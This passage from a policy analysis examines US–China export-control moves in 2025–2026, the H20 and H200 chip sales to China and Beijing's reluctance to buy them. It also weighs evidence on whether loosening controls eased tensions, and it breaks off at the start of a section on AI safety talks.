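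Scott Kennedy of the Center for Strategic and International Studies, a Washington think tank, thought the two governments might negotiate up to the January deadline. He told Ganglani that the main dispute had shifted from tariffs to export controls. The leaders were due to meet again in December at the Group of 20 summit in Florida.

China's next action was conciliatory. On 24 November, a week after threatening countermeasures, it extended its suspension of the ban on gallium, germanium and antimony until 27 January 2027. The suspension was due to expire three days later, and China could easily have let it lapse and presented that as its response to the remote-access rule. The extension suggests that China valued the truce more than immediate retaliation, though renewing for only two months kept the threat of reinstating the ban available for the next round of talks.

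The arguments continued on 30 November, when three American agencies issued an advisory warning businesses about several new Chinese laws. China's Commerce Ministry replied the next day that the advisory smeared China's legal system and that American export controls and sanctions were to blame for the risks companies faced. It urged Washington to stop introducing restrictions on China but announced no new measures, according to Xinhua's *Chinese commerce ministry firmly opposes U.S. business advisory on China* (2026).

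### Moves and answers

The table lists the main steps in order. It classes tariff cuts as loosening and the renewal of a suspension as restraint, because a renewal lets the other side keep what it had but gives it nothing new. The last column names the event each step answered or carried out, where there was a clear one.

The United States moved first in most of the exchanges of restrictions after Geneva. That count depends on treating China's slow rare-earth licensing as a failure to loosen an existing control. If it was a deliberate new restriction, as American officials believed, China shares responsibility for the first breakdown.

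| Date | Who moved | Move | Kind | In response to |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 4 April 2025 | China | Rare-earth licences, sanctions on American firms | Escalation | US tariffs |
| 12 May 2025 | Both | Tariff cuts for 90 days | Loosening | Geneva talks |
| 13 May 2025 | US | Guidance against using Huawei's AI chips | Escalation | |
| May–June 2025 | US | Limits on chip-design software, ethane and other goods | Escalation | Slow rare-earth licences |
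| June 2025 | China | Agreement to resume rare-earth licences | Loosening | London talks |
| 2–3 July 2025 | US | End of the limits on software and ethane | Loosening | London talks |
| July 2025 | US | Promise to license the H20 again | Loosening | Disputed |
| 11 August 2025 | Both | Tariff truce extended to 10 November | Restraint | Further talks |
| 12 September 2025 | US | 23 Chinese organisations added to the Entity List | Escalation | |
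| 13 September 2025 | China | Two investigations concerning American chips | Escalation | Entity List additions |
| 29 September 2025 | US | Affiliates rule | Escalation | |
| 9 October 2025 | China | Rare-earth expansion | Escalation | Affiliates rule, by China's account |
| 10 October 2025 | US | Threat of a 100% tariff and software controls | Escalation, threatened | Rare-earth expansion |
| 10 November 2025 | US | Affiliates rule suspended, fentanyl tariff halved | Loosening | Busan meeting |
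| November 2025 | China | October measures suspended | Mostly restraint | Busan meeting |
| November 2025 | China | Ban on gallium, germanium and antimony suspended | Loosening | Busan meeting |
| January 2026 | US | H200 moved to case-by-case review | Loosening | |
| By August 2026 | US | Telecommunications and forced-labour measures | Escalation | |
| 5 August 2026 | China | Drone controls, sanctions and an investigation | Escalation | The US measures above |
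| Mid-October 2026 | China | Draft controls on 23 AI technologies | Escalation, proposed | |
| By 20 October 2026 | US | Civilian agencies told to stop using Chinese AI | Escalation | |
| 9 November 2026 | Both | Suspensions renewed to 10 January 2027 | Restraint | Washington summit |
| 16 November 2026 | US | Remote-access rule announced | Escalation | |
| 24 November 2026 | China | Mineral suspension renewed to 27 January 2027 | Restraint | |

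## What did selling H20 and H200 chips to China achieve?

While the two governments were negotiating their truces, the United States lifted its block on selling two AI chips to China, the H20 in July 2025 and the much faster H200 that December. Chinese companies wanted both chips, but the Chinese government prevented most purchases. The two decisions are the closest there has been to a direct test of easing chip controls to build confidence, although the US government never presented either as a goodwill gesture.

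### The H20 ban and its reversal

On 9 April 2025 the US government told Nvidia it needed a licence to sell the H20 in China, because buyers might use the chips in a supercomputer. The requirement covered any chip that matched the H20's memory bandwidth or the speed of its links to other chips, so officials now controlled memory bandwidth, which their published formula had left out. Nvidia took a $4.5 billion charge for chips and supplies it could no longer use.

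The ban lasted about three months. On 14 July Nvidia said the government had assured it that it would grant licences. Commerce Secretary Howard Lutnick linked the reversal to Chinese rare-earth magnets. He also told CNBC that the United States was not selling China even its third-best chip, and that the aim was to get Chinese developers "addicted to the American technology stack".

In August, the US government gained another reason to allow the sales when Nvidia and its rival AMD agreed to give it 15% of their revenue from selling the H20 and AMD's comparable MI308 in China. President Trump said he had asked for 20%, and he called the H20 obsolete. The arrangement was legally awkward because the US Constitution forbids taxes on exports and the Export Control Reform Act bars officials from charging for licence applications. By November, the government had not published a regulation for collecting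 the money.

By the logic of costly signals, a sale defended on these grounds could tell Beijing very little about American intentions.

### How Beijing answered the H20 offer

In its response on 18 July, China's Commerce Ministry noted that Washington had approved the sales on its own initiative, complained about the American guidance against Huawei's chips, and urged the United States to keep removing "unreasonable" trade restrictions. The ministry treated the sales as the partial correction of a wrong, for which China owed nothing in return.

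On 31 July China's internet regulator, the Cyberspace Administration, summoned Nvidia to explain alleged "backdoor" risks in the H20, meaning hidden features that would let an outsider track the chip or switch it off. The regulator said that American lawmakers wanted exported chips to carry tracking features, and that American experts had described Nvidia's tracking technology as mature. Nvidia replied that its chips had no backdoors or kill switches, and the regulator published no evidence that they did. The American proposal to track chips was meant to make exports safer for the United States, but it gave China a reason to refuse the chips.

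In August Chinese officials asked companies to justify their H20 orders and discouraged purchases, especially for government work. A social media account linked to the state broadcaster wrote that the chip was neither advanced nor safe, and that customers could choose not to buy it. The Financial Times reported that Lutnick's remark about addiction helped provoke the campaign because senior Chinese officials found it insulting.

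Nvidia sold $4.6 billion worth of H20s in the quarter when the ban began and about $50 million worth in the quarter after the reversal. A 15% share of the $50 million would be $7.5 million.

### The H200 decision and its conditions

On 8 December 2025 Trump announced that Nvidia could sell the H200 to approved Chinese customers, with 25% going to the US government. Chris McGuire, in the Council on Foreign Relations' *The Consequences of Exporting Nvidia's H200 Chips to China*, calculated that the H200 was more than six times as powerful as the best American AI chip then available in China. Osgood had advised taking larger steps only after a genuine response to smaller ones, but Washington took this much larger step after China had turned down the H20.

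Huawei's progress may have been part of the reason for allowing H200 sales. In a letter to Lutnick, the House Select Committee on China (2025) cited reports that White House officials thought a Huawei system of 384 linked chips performed as well as Nvidia's best system of the time. The officials also expected Huawei to be able to make "a few million" of its Ascend 910C chips in 2026. On this view, selling the H200 gave China little that it would not soon have anyway. The committee objected that Huawei was getting around American controls by linking more and more of its weaker chips.

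In the Bureau of Industry and Security's press release *Department of Commerce Revises License Review Policy for Semiconductors Exported to China* (2026), Under Secretary Jeffrey Kessler justified controlled sales by saying they would "strengthen the American technology ecosystem". The release did not mention relations with China.

The rule took effect on 15 January 2026. The Bureau of Industry and Security's *Revision to License Review Policy for Advanced Computing Commodities* (2026) requires that a chip already have been on sale in the United States, in addition to meeting the limits on computing speed and memory bandwidth described earlier. Officials seem to have set the two limits just above the specifications of AMD's MI325X, which has a TPP of about 20,900 against a ceiling of 21,000, and a bandwidth of 6,000 gigabytes per second against a ceiling of 6,500. The H200 is well below both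 limits.

An exporter must also meet conditions on testing, supply and customers. An independent laboratory headquartered in the United States must test a sample from every shipment, on American soil, to confirm that the chips are no faster than stated in the application. The exporter must certify that the sale will not delay any American order or use factory capacity that would otherwise make equally good or better chips for American customers.

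The total computing speed of a chip model's exports to China and Macau may not exceed half that of the units American customers have received since it went on sale. Since the chips are identical, this allows at most one exported chip for every two shipped to American customers. To export 880,000 chips, for example, Nvidia and AMD together would need to have shipped at least 1.76 million to American customers.

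The customer conditions extend to operations inside the Chinese data centre. Military users, military-intelligence users and anyone on the Entity List may not receive the chips or use them remotely. The buyer has to describe its physical security and how it screens its own customers. The exporter must then give BIS a list of the intended remote users from China and seven other places, including Russia and Iran. Unless BIS agrees, a company that rents out the chips may not pass model weights trained on them to anyone not named in the application. A Chinese cloud company that bought H200s would therefore have to reveal its customers to an American agency, a demanding condition when its government had just accused Nvidia of hiding tracking features.

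The rule favours only chips exported from the United States. BIS kept the presumption of denial for shipments from other countries and for Chinese companies' data centres abroad. Since TSMC makes the H200 in Taiwan, Nvidia has to bring the chips into the United States before sending them to China, which is how the government collects its share. The law firm Morgan Lewis' *BIS Revises Export Review Policy for Advanced AI Chips Destined for China* (2026) notes that the administration raised tariffs at the same time on chips within the same performance limits. According to a legal commentary on JD Supra, it did so under Section 232, which covers imports that affect national security. By taxing the chips as imports, the government avoids, at least in form, the ban on taxing exports.

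### From approval to delivery

For months the new policy produced almost no trade. On 24 February a Commerce Department official told Congress that Nvidia had not yet sold any H200s to China, according to Bloomberg's *Nvidia Has Sold Zero H200s to China, Top US Export Enforcer Says* (2026). By May the department had cleared about ten Chinese companies, but none had received any chips. In July Kessler told a House committee that there had been "minimal exports", as Shepardson and Freifeld reported. Kessler's answer covered Hong Kong as well as the mainland, according to Quaggin's *US says Nvidia's H200 exports to China remain 'trivial' despite approvals* (2026).

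American licensing was slow, but it was not the main obstacle. Nvidia says the review took more than six months and came with strict conditions. The Information's *U.S. Commerce Department Rushed to Clear Nvidia H200 Exports to China* cites three people who said Kessler had pressed his staff to approve sales faster. Both accounts can be true if the process began slowly.

The scale of the approvals became public on 19 November 2026, when Brian Mast, the Republican chairman of the House Foreign Affairs Committee, used a power in the Export Control Reform Act to release licensing records. ABC News' *Treasury secretary says no further restrictions needed for Nvidia chip exports* (2026) summarises them. By 11 May, BIS had approved the sale of 879,868 Nvidia and AMD chips across 21 applications, about a quarter of the more than 3.4 million the companies had requested in those applications.

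Tencent and its subsidiaries had approval for 150,000 chips, Alibaba for 75,000, Baidu for 43,000 and the carmaker BYD for 4,000. The Pentagon has identified all four as having ties to the Chinese military, and together they account for 31% of the approved chips. The Pentagon's list is separate from the January rule's definition of a military user, so the approvals did not necessarily break the rule. The House Foreign Affairs Committee's *Chairman Brian Mast Exercises Legislative Authority to Publicly Release AI Chip License* (2026) adds that some of Nvidia's applications relied on companies that may have been fronts for smuggling. Nvidia says its shipments were legal and authorised.

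None of these figures counts chips that arrived. EconoTimes' *U.S. Records Show Approvals for More Than 879,000 AI Chips for China* (2026) reports that the entries are labelled "Approved, not shipped". The best evidence on deliveries is AsiaOne's *Nvidia chips pile up in Hong Kong as China withholds import approval* (2026), a Reuters story based on unnamed sources.

| Stage | Chips | As of |
|---|---|---|
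| Nvidia and AMD asked to sell | More than 3.4 million | 11 May 2026 |
| United States approved | 879,868 | 11 May 2026 |
| China might let in, by one report | Fewer than 200,000 H200s | July 2026 |
| Waiting in Hong Kong | About 600,000 H200s | Early November 2026 |
| Reached Chinese internet companies | About 10,000 H200s each for several firms | Early November 2026 |

Nvidia's accounts suggest a smaller trade than the Hong Kong figure does, and the company refers to "limited shipments". It sold $2.4 billion of licensed chips and related products to China in the quarter to 25 October, according to AsiaOne's *Nvidia stops shipping US-approved AI chips to China* (2026). If an H200 costs about $25,000, that is at most 96,000 chips, whereas 600,000 would have cost about $15 billion. Nvidia may not yet have recorded most of the sales, middlemen may have bought some of the stock elsewhere, or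 the two people who gave Reuters the Hong Kong figure may have been wrong.

Even so, licensed sales had not created the danger that opponents feared. McGuire had warned that three million H200s in a year would at least triple the AI computing power that China could add at home. On the estimate above, Nvidia's recorded sales for the quarter were about 3% of that number. The US government's 25% would have been around $600 million if customs officials valued the chips at their sale price.

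### Why had Nvidia stopped shipping by November 2026?

Colette Kress, then Nvidia's interim chief executive, told investors on 17 November that the company was no longer shipping licensed chips of the H200's generation to China and had left them out of its sales forecast. She gave no reason and did not say whether the halt was permanent.

The most likely cause is China's refusal to approve large imports. With hundreds of thousands of chips reportedly stuck in Hong Kong, Nvidia had little reason to send more. Chinese buyers still wanted the chips. AsiaOne reports that a server with eight H200s was selling in mainland China for more than 6 million yuan by the end of October, about three times the price a year earlier. Some buyers were getting small quantities through intermediaries.

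The US government does not seem to have stopped the trade. An Nvidia spokesperson said the shipments had ended despite earlier approvals, and Bessent said on 20 November that the H200 needed no further restrictions. But American politics may have contributed to the halt. Congress was preparing tighter rules, and the sudden resignation of Nvidia's chief executive, Jensen Huang, had drawn attention to the company's business with Megaspeed. Nvidia might well have preferred to pause shipments to China, even if its licences allowed them.

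### What does Beijing want instead?

In public, Chinese officials have fairly consistently asked the United States to remove its controls as a whole, while telling Chinese companies to prepare for the controls to stay. In April 2025 Xi Jinping told the Communist Party's Politburo that China must become self-reliant in AI, including in advanced chips. The party's recommendations for the 2026–2030 five-year plan, published that October, called for "extraordinary measures" to achieve breakthroughs in semiconductors.

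Some Chinese scholars want to go further than rationing Nvidia's chips. Wei Shaojun, a professor at Tsinghua University and a vice president of China's semiconductor industry association, told a forum in Singapore in September 2025 that China and other Asian countries should stop building their AI on Nvidia's processors. He worried that copying the American approach would leave the region permanently dependent.

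The Financial Times reported in August 2025 that Chinese officials had privately told experts in Washington they wanted easier access to high-bandwidth memory. Huawei needs that memory for its own processors, so the request is consistent with Beijing's public position on self-reliance.

Analysts have explained China's reluctance to buy the chips in three ways. The first is that it follows from the policy of self-reliance. Zongyuan Zoe Liu, also of the Council on Foreign Relations, argues that China buys foreign technology to learn from it and build its own later. David Sacks, the White House adviser who had hoped to deny Huawei a large market, came to a similar view. *Nvidia H200 Chip China Export Review Process Eased by the US* (Roy, 2026) quotes a headline that has him saying China was "rejecting" the H200 and outfoxing the American strategy.

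The best evidence for this reading is that in July 2026 Chinese officials reportedly told Alibaba, ByteDance, DeepSeek and others that they could buy limited numbers of H200s for training but should prioritise Chinese processors for inference. A government would ration imports this way if it wanted to protect its chipmakers without holding back its AI developers on tasks for which domestic chips were not good enough.

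It is also the reverse of what advocates of the inference-chip proposal would offer, because Beijing wants to keep the inference market for its own companies. Offering inference chips as a goodwill gesture might therefore please Alibaba but annoy the planners who decide whether Alibaba may buy them.

Not all Chinese companies share the planners' priorities. Reuters reported in October 2026 that ByteDance, Alibaba and Tencent had ordered more than 3 million of Nvidia's RTX Pro 5500 cards, a less powerful product that complies with the export rules, worth over $35 billion at list prices. The cards may not be delivered, since Chinese regulators told companies in September 2025 to stop buying a similar card, the RTX Pro 6000D. But the size of the order suggests that the companies expected at least some to get through. If officials let them in, the self-reliance policy is looser than the treatment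 of the H20 and H200 implies.

A second reading is that Beijing acted out of distrust, more of the supply than of the chips themselves. Washington had banned the H20 without notice, lifted the ban three months later and then asked for a share of the revenue, so a Chinese planner could reasonably expect another reversal at any time. The H20 inquiry and the special pressure on government users suggest that Beijing distrusts the chips too, but a regulator who really believed that Nvidia's chips contained kill switches would be unlikely to let the country's leading AI developers train their models on them. Distrust of the supply leads to self-reliance, so the two motives are hard to separate in practice.

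The third possibility is that China was holding out for better chips. Michael Horowitz, another Council on Foreign Relations expert, predicted in December 2025 that Beijing might turn down the H200, as it had the H20, and then ask for Nvidia's newer Blackwell chips. Refusing the H20 did, in a sense, work, because four months later Washington offered the far better H200. But if China had wanted a better chip, it should have accepted the H200 more readily than the H20. Instead it restricted both, and continued to do so while Congress was moving to keep Blackwell chips from China.

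Bargaining may still have played a part, since a country that appears not to need a product can demand more in return for accepting it. But the self-reliance explanation fits the most facts, and it is the least encouraging for the proposal. Washington could offer better chips if Beijing wanted them, and might ease distrust by keeping its rules stable for several years, but it has much less to offer a government that sees buying the chips as the problem.

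### Did China give anything in return?

The claim that China made a concession is stronger for the H20 than for the H200, but the order of events fits poorly with Lutnick's account that the United States traded the chips for rare-earth magnets. Chinese customs figures show that magnet exports to the United States rose to 353 tonnes in June, more than seven times the May figure, before Washington announced in July that it would allow H20 sales again. The United States had also already given China something for the magnets by restoring sales of chip-design software and ethane at the start of July.

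The negotiators may have privately agreed in London that the US would later allow H20 sales, but China's Commerce Ministry gave no sign of this and described the decision as Washington's own initiative. At most, then, allowing the sales was a delayed US concession in return for something China was already delivering. China made no new concession after the reversal, and its first official action was to summon Nvidia.

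There is even less evidence that China gave anything in return for the H200. Neither government named a Chinese measure that depended on the sales, and the announcement of the licensing policy came more than five weeks after the Busan meeting, where each side had already listed what it would suspend. AsiaOne does describe the policy as an arrangement the two governments had negotiated, and Trump said Xi had "responded positively" when told of it.

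China's conduct in November 2026 also counts against a hidden bargain. A week after Kress said that the shipments had stopped, Beijing renewed its suspension of the ban on gallium, germanium and antimony. If China had been supplying minerals in exchange for H200s, the end of the shipments would have been an obvious reason to let that suspension lapse. (Since China itself was blocking most of the chips, it could hardly have complained of a breach.)

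Neither sale followed Osgood's rules. American officials did not present the licences as a step towards lower tension or invite a response. They boasted about China's dependence on American chips, and the government took a cut of the proceeds. The two cases do not refute Osgood's theory, since a more careful gesture might do better. But they raise doubts about whether Washington could make such a gesture with AI chips, because the arguments about revenue and market share that won the sales political support also weakened the signal.

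## Did loosening controls cause the calmer periods?

Relations calmed after some decisions to loosen controls, most clearly after the Busan meeting. Lin, Hart and colleagues (2026) wrote in *Surveying the Experts* that relations "stabilized somewhat" after the agreements of late 2025. We would expect this pattern whether loosening controls lowers tension or governments loosen controls because they have already decided to calm relations.

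Suspending the affiliates rule probably helped keep most of China's October 2025 rare-earth rules from taking effect, because the two governments agreed to exchange one for the other. There is much less evidence that loosening older controls, such as the limits on chips, made either government more restrained afterwards.

### What would a fair test need?

For this test, escalation means a new or tighter control, tariff, sanction or investigation that one state aims at the other. Some cases are hard to classify. China's summoning of Nvidia over the H20 might count as an investigation, and Trump's threat of a 100% tariff might count even though he dropped it. A simple count also gives sanctions on one testing company the same weight as licensing rules for most of the world's rare earths. Researchers should decide how to classify and weight such cases before they look at the results, or they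 may make choices that favour their own theory.

The test also needs a comparison, ideally a time when Washington nearly loosened a control but held back for a reason unrelated to China, such as a procedural delay. The events of 2025 and 2026 include no obvious example. The easiest substitute is the period just before each loosening, but governments often make concessions at the height of a crisis, and many crises fade anyway. Relations could therefore be calmer after a loosening even if it had no effect.

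Finally, the test has to separate the effect of loosening controls from that of other friendly steps. At Busan the United States suspended the affiliates rule and halved a tariff at the same time, so either could have produced the calm that followed.

| US decision | Export control loosened? | Tariff on China cut? | Next clear escalation by either side |
|---|---|---|---|
| Geneva truce, 12 May 2025 | No | Yes | 1 day later |
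| H20 sales allowed, 14 July 2025 | Yes | No | 60 days later |
| Busan suspensions, 10 November 2025 | Yes | Yes | By August 2026 |
| H200 policy eased, 15 January 2026 | Yes | No | By August 2026 |

The table does not clearly show that loosening controls caused the calmer periods. Calm was shortest after the Geneva truce, when the United States cut only tariffs, which seems to favour loosening. But those tariff cuts were still in force in July, and Washington had just restored sales of chip-design software. The periods after Busan and after the H200 decision also overlap almost completely, so they are not two separate cases.

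Restraint is harder to measure than loosening, because officials often leave no public record of controls they decide not to adopt. After the Madrid talks of September 2025, Treasury Secretary Scott Bessent said China had got "the promise of things that won't happen rather than taking things off", according to ChinaFile's *Chips and Soybeans*, a collection of expert comments. The affiliates rule took effect two weeks later. Outsiders cannot tell whether the promise did not cover the rule or Washington broke the promise.

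### How the time window changes the verdict

Whether calm followed the H20 decision depends on the length of the window. The 30 days after 14 July 2025 were fairly calm. The two governments extended their tariff truce, and the only hostile step was China's summoning of Nvidia. A 120-day window runs to 11 November and includes the worst clash of that autumn, with the affiliates rule and China's expansion of rare-earth export controls. ChinaFile reports that Beijing also put six more American companies on its sanctions and export-control lists on 25 September, within the longer window.

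The table counts the main escalations by both countries, including the Nvidia summons and the 100% tariff threat. Each country's tariff increases of spring 2025 count as one step.

| Window | Escalations before the H20 decision | Escalations after it |
|---|---|---|
| 30 days | 0 | 1 |
| 120 days | 6 | 9 |

The decision looks harmless and perhaps mildly helpful over the short window, but relations got worse over the long one. The long window ends the day after both governments suspended many of their autumn measures, so a researcher who looked only at the last day would call the decision a success.

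Thirty days is long enough for officials to issue a licence but usually too short for them to draft a major rule. A longer window captures new rules, but also more events unrelated to the original decision. A careful researcher would therefore report results for several windows and trust a result only if it held in most of them. The apparent calm after the H20 decision does not appear in most windows.

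### What else could explain the calm?

Four other explanations are plausible, and each predicts a somewhat different pattern.

| Explanation | What it predicts |
|---|---|
| Reciprocity | Each side answers loosening with loosening and escalation with escalation |
| Mutual vulnerability | Both sides avoid steps that would provoke the other's most damaging reply, even if nobody has loosened anything |
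| Successful summits | New controls are rarer before leaders meet than afterwards |
| Buying time | Both sides prolong the truce while they look for other suppliers, and grow bolder as they find them |

Loosening could work through reciprocity, but the record supports this better for hostile steps than for friendly ones. An article in China Leadership Monitor, a journal on Chinese politics, describes how China answered Trump's first, fairly moderate tariff increases of 2025 with symbolic retaliation. China retaliated much more heavily once American tariffs soared in April. The London exchange of software for magnets also fits reciprocity. But China gave nothing identifiable in return for the H20 or the H200, and it renewed its suspension of the gallium and germanium ban about a week after Washington announced the remote-access rule, when strict reciprocity would have led it to tighten something.

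Under mutual vulnerability, each side holds back because the other can hurt it. American factories depend on Chinese magnets and Chinese AI developers on American chips, and neither can replace them quickly. One ChinaFile contributor wrote in September 2025 that the risk of Beijing withholding mineral licences again was making the Trump administration less willing to expand chip controls. In *Rethinking the "Small Yard, High Fence" Framework*, Triolo expects China's licensing system to constrain American policy for a decade. He also reports that the Pentagon withdrew an updated list of Chinese military companies in February 2026 after White House pressure. China showed similar caution that August, when it retaliated over several issues but left rare earths alone.

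This explanation does not easily account for the affiliates rule or the remote-access rule. Washington issued the affiliates rule only months after a magnet shortage had shown what China could do. In the month of the remote-access rule, Chinese rare-earth shipments were still far below their earlier level, according to AsiaOne's *As Trump basks in summit pomp, China's Xi strengthens his hand* (2026), so officials are unlikely to have forgotten the danger. Perhaps fear deters only the largest steps, or officials misjudge how far they can go. But if we call every new control small enough to be safe, no evidence could count against the explanation.

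Leaders wanted successful summits, which explains some of the timing. The United States announced an extension of the truce just before Xi's visit in September 2026, and the Pentagon withdrew its list while Trump was planning a trip to Beijing. The Chinese scholar Jia Qingguo credits the Busan meeting and the planned state visit with creating favourable conditions for stability. Another ChinaFile contributor argued that Chinese officials had used the prospect of a summit to win American concessions on export controls. If so, the wish for a summit produced both the loosening and the calm, and the loosening itself may have contributed little to the calm.

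Yet China announced its rare-earth expansion three weeks before Busan, and the remote-access rule took effect on the day Trump and Xi met in Shenzhen. The Geneva and London deals involved no leaders' meeting. Brookings' *Why Beijing isn't taking the bait with Trump* notes that the administration restricted imports of Chinese drones and robots while making conciliatory statements about Xi. Leaders may sometimes escalate before a summit to have something to trade away, but an explanation that allows for both calm and escalation before a summit does not predict much.

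The last possibility is that both governments are buying time. China has rationed Nvidia's chips to protect its own chipmakers, and the United States is paying for new mineral supplies, which Triolo expects to cost hundreds of billions of dollars and take many years. Shen Weizhong, a former Chinese foreign ministry official, told Reuters that the Chinese "won't fulfil their side of a promise all at once" and have learned to do it step by step. Reuters added that holding back concessions preserves their leverage.

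A government that mainly wanted time should prefer a long truce, but in November 2026 both sides renewed their main suspensions for only two months. China's October 2025 rules were also an odd choice for a country that still needed American technology, because they gave Washington a reason to cut it off. The most distinctive prediction is that each side will grow bolder as it becomes less dependent on the other. This cannot be tested yet because most of the new mines, refineries and chip factories are years away.

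Mutual vulnerability seems to best explain why the conflict stayed limited, while summits help explain when the governments renewed their truces. Loosening controls could still have helped both sides reach a calm they wanted for other reasons. The negotiators in London may have been looking for a way out of the conflict, but Chinese chip designers still needed their software back and American carmakers needed magnets.

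### What do older records of diplomacy show?

Political scientists have studied reciprocity with event data. They take news reports of what one government did to another, score each act from hostile to cooperative, and add up the scores for each period. *Three-Way Street* (Goldstein and Freeman, 1990) used three such data sets to study the United States, the Soviet Union and China from 1948 to the late 1980s.

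Their method, vector autoregression, estimates how each country's behaviour depends on its own earlier behaviour and on that of the others. In simplified form, one of the equations is:

US acts towards China now = a + b × (US acts towards China before) + c × (Chinese acts towards the US before) + d × (Soviet acts before) + error

If b is large, American policy mostly continues out of habit. A positive c means that Washington tends to answer Beijing's cooperation with cooperation and its hostility with hostility, and d measures Washington's reaction to the third country. Goldstein and Freeman found that the three powers reciprocated, and that relations improved in a pattern of "two steps forward, one step back". They also traced six cooperative initiatives, including Nixon's 1972 visit to China and Gorbachev's 1985 halt to nuclear tests.

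*U.S.-Soviet-Chinese Relations* (1991), by the same researchers, described the behaviour of all three countries as a fairly stable mix of bureaucratic routine and reciprocity. The links between them were asymmetrical, so we can't assume that Beijing responds to Washington as strongly as Washington responds to Beijing.

Reciprocity of this kind may not produce lasting calm. In an invented example, each side repeats half of its own last move and returns 30% of the other's. If China makes a friendly gesture worth 10 points, the United States returns 3 points in the next period. After ten periods with no further gestures, American behaviour is about half a point friendlier than before. A researcher would find clear reciprocity in such data, even though relations had returned almost to where they started.

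*Reciprocity, Triangularity, and Cooperation in the Middle East, 1979-97* (Goldstein, Pevehouse and colleagues, 2001) found something similar when it applied the method to 12 pairs of states, using events that a computer had coded from news reports. Reciprocity was widespread and appeared in nearly all the pairs with sustained conflicts, but it did not predict which pairs would become more cooperative in the long run. The study concluded that states needed either reciprocity or a pattern of responding to American actions to increase long-term cooperation, but that neither was enough.

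These studies make it plausible that a friendly step will get some response. But they combine many kinds of diplomatic acts and do not estimate the effect of relaxing an export control. The Cold War data also predate China's current hold over minerals that American industry needs.

### Can newspapers measure tension?

*U.S.-China Tension* (Rogers, Sun and Sun, 2024) builds a monthly index of tension from seven large American newspapers. An article counts if it mentions both countries, a disputed issue and a word that suggests tension. To choose the tension words, six research assistants read about 4,000 articles and picked out more than 900 on rising tension, which the researchers analysed with software. The researchers divided the number of matching articles by each newspaper's total output, adjusted for differences between newspapers, and scaled the index to average 100.

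The index covers January 1993 to September 2023. It rose when the United States raised tariffs in May and June 2019, and it peaked in March 2020, when the US government was blaming China for the coronavirus outbreak. It has stayed above average since 2015. It also moves with other signs of tension, including the share of bills in Congress that are hostile to China and how often the two countries vote differently at the United Nations.

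Rogers and colleagues then split the index into a part about concrete actions and a part about uncertainty. American companies invested less when tension rose, and the link was usually stronger for the uncertainty part. Rogers and colleagues suggest that even a tense relationship with many restrictions might do limited economic damage if companies knew what to expect. By that reasoning, the two-month suspensions of November 2026 give companies only limited relief.

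The published series ends too early to cover the truces of 2025 and 2026. Even an updated version would have only one or two readings in a 30-day window and about four in a 120-day one. An article announcing a truce might also raise the index, since it would probably mention the trade war. At a 2024 workshop, recorded in the Hoover Institution's *U.S.-China Tension* (2024), Bo Sun said causal claims were inherently hard to make in this setting. She and her colleagues had separated technology from trade in one version of the index but had not yet studied how the effects differed.

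### How do people react when controls change?

*Chinese Public Wants a Balanced Approach to the United States*, by Kafura, Smeltz and colleagues, reports a telephone survey of 1,002 adults in mainland China between 25 April and 16 June 2025. The two governments announced the Geneva truce on 12 May, during the survey, so the researchers could compare answers from before and after it.

| Answer | Before the truce | After the truce |
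|---|---|---|
| The United States is a friend to China | 13% | 20% |
| China should pursue friendly cooperation with it | 18% | 28% |
| Trade with it strengthens China's security | 68% | 74% |

If about half the interviews fell on each side of the date, as the overall averages suggest, the sampling error on these changes is roughly 6 to 8 percentage points. The rise in support for cooperation is therefore fairly reliable, the rise in friendship only just exceeds the margin, and the change on trade could be chance. People reached later may also have differed from those who answered early. The survey suggests that a truce can quickly improve opinion, but in Geneva the United States had cut tariffs, not export controls.

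Chinese attitudes to chip controls are less conciliatory. *Chinese Public Expect to be Treated as Equals in Trade* (Zeller, Sexton and Liu, 2026) reports a survey of 2,506 people conducted between late October 2025 and 1 January 2026. Asked how China should respond to American limits on chip exports, 40% chose restricting rare earths, 35% chose investing more in Chinese chips, 21% chose getting round the limits through other countries, and only 4% chose negotiation. These answers show support for retaliation if the limits stay, but they don't show what people would want China to do if Washington relaxed them.

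Americans also view tariffs and technology differently. *Americans Say US Tariffs on China Have Been Bad for Both Nations* (2026), from the Chicago Council on Global Affairs, reports spring 2026 surveys in which 72% supported lower tariffs in exchange for Chinese farm purchases and 69% wanted to ban sales of sensitive high technology to China. A president who loosens a chip control should therefore expect more opposition at home than one who cuts a tariff, so it is risky to apply evidence about tariff cuts to chips.

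Experiments can separate causes better because researchers randomly assign what each person reads. *Public responses to foreign protectionism* (2023) reports three such experiments in China, in which reading about American protectionism reduced support for trade, partly because people wanted to retaliate against the United States. Parallel experiments on technology cooperation gave the same result. However, these experiments tested new barriers, and removing barriers may not have an equal and opposite effect on public opinion.

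*How promise-breaking in trade rhetoric shapes attitudes toward bilateral US–China trade cooperation* gives a reason to doubt that loosening controls would improve relations. In experiments with 4,181 Americans and Chinese, people reacted more strongly to statements about a trading partner's past bad behaviour than to statements about its past good behaviour. If governments react in the same way, loosening a control and later restoring it could make relations worse than never loosening it.

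The order of concessions matters too. *The Problem of Sanctions Relief* describes experiments in which Chinese respondents were more willing to see their government concede if the United States lifted its sanctions immediately. Americans preferred to keep the sanctions until China had followed through on its concessions. A goodwill gesture would therefore fit the order Chinese respondents preferred but go against American preferences.

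*US Public and Economic Coercion* (2026) describes a planned experiment on how much Americans would pay for economic pressure on China and Canada, but it has no results yet. Public opinion is also limited evidence here, because ordinary people do not write export controls and Chinese survey respondents may hide their real views.

### Why is there no firm estimate?

No published study appears to isolate how loosening an export control affected what the United States or China did next. There have been too few cases for such a study to give a reliable answer.

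Suppose calm followed three of four decisions to loosen controls but occurred in only one of four comparison periods. This would not be strong evidence that loosening caused the calm. If loosening had no effect, chance would still produce a result at least this favourable about 24% of the time, because 17 of the 70 ways to distribute four calm periods among eight put at least three after a loosening.

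By a standard calculation, a study would need about 55 loosenings and 55 comparison periods to have an 80% chance of detecting that loosening raised the likelihood of calm from 50% to 75%. The United States made about four such decisions in the 20 months after April 2025, and at that pace it would take more than twenty years to reach 55. Those four also provide less evidence than four separate cases would, because Washington restored software sales and reversed the H20 ban within two weeks of each other.

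Researchers could learn more by studying a narrower outcome, such as whether China's Commerce Ministry processes rare-earth export applications faster after an American concession. The ministry handles many applications, so the study could draw on far more than four observations, though it would not show whether the two governments trusted each other more.

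## Should chip controls be traded for an agreement on AI safety?

Selling chips to China has won little in return, so some analysts would ask for an agreement on AI safety in exchange, meaning shared standards or limits to keep advanced models from causing serious harm through accident or misuse. Others would tighten the controls and still seek an agreement, or keep the two issues separate. The debate became more practical in 2026, when the US and Chinese governments began official talks on AI.

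### The official AI dialogue since May 2026

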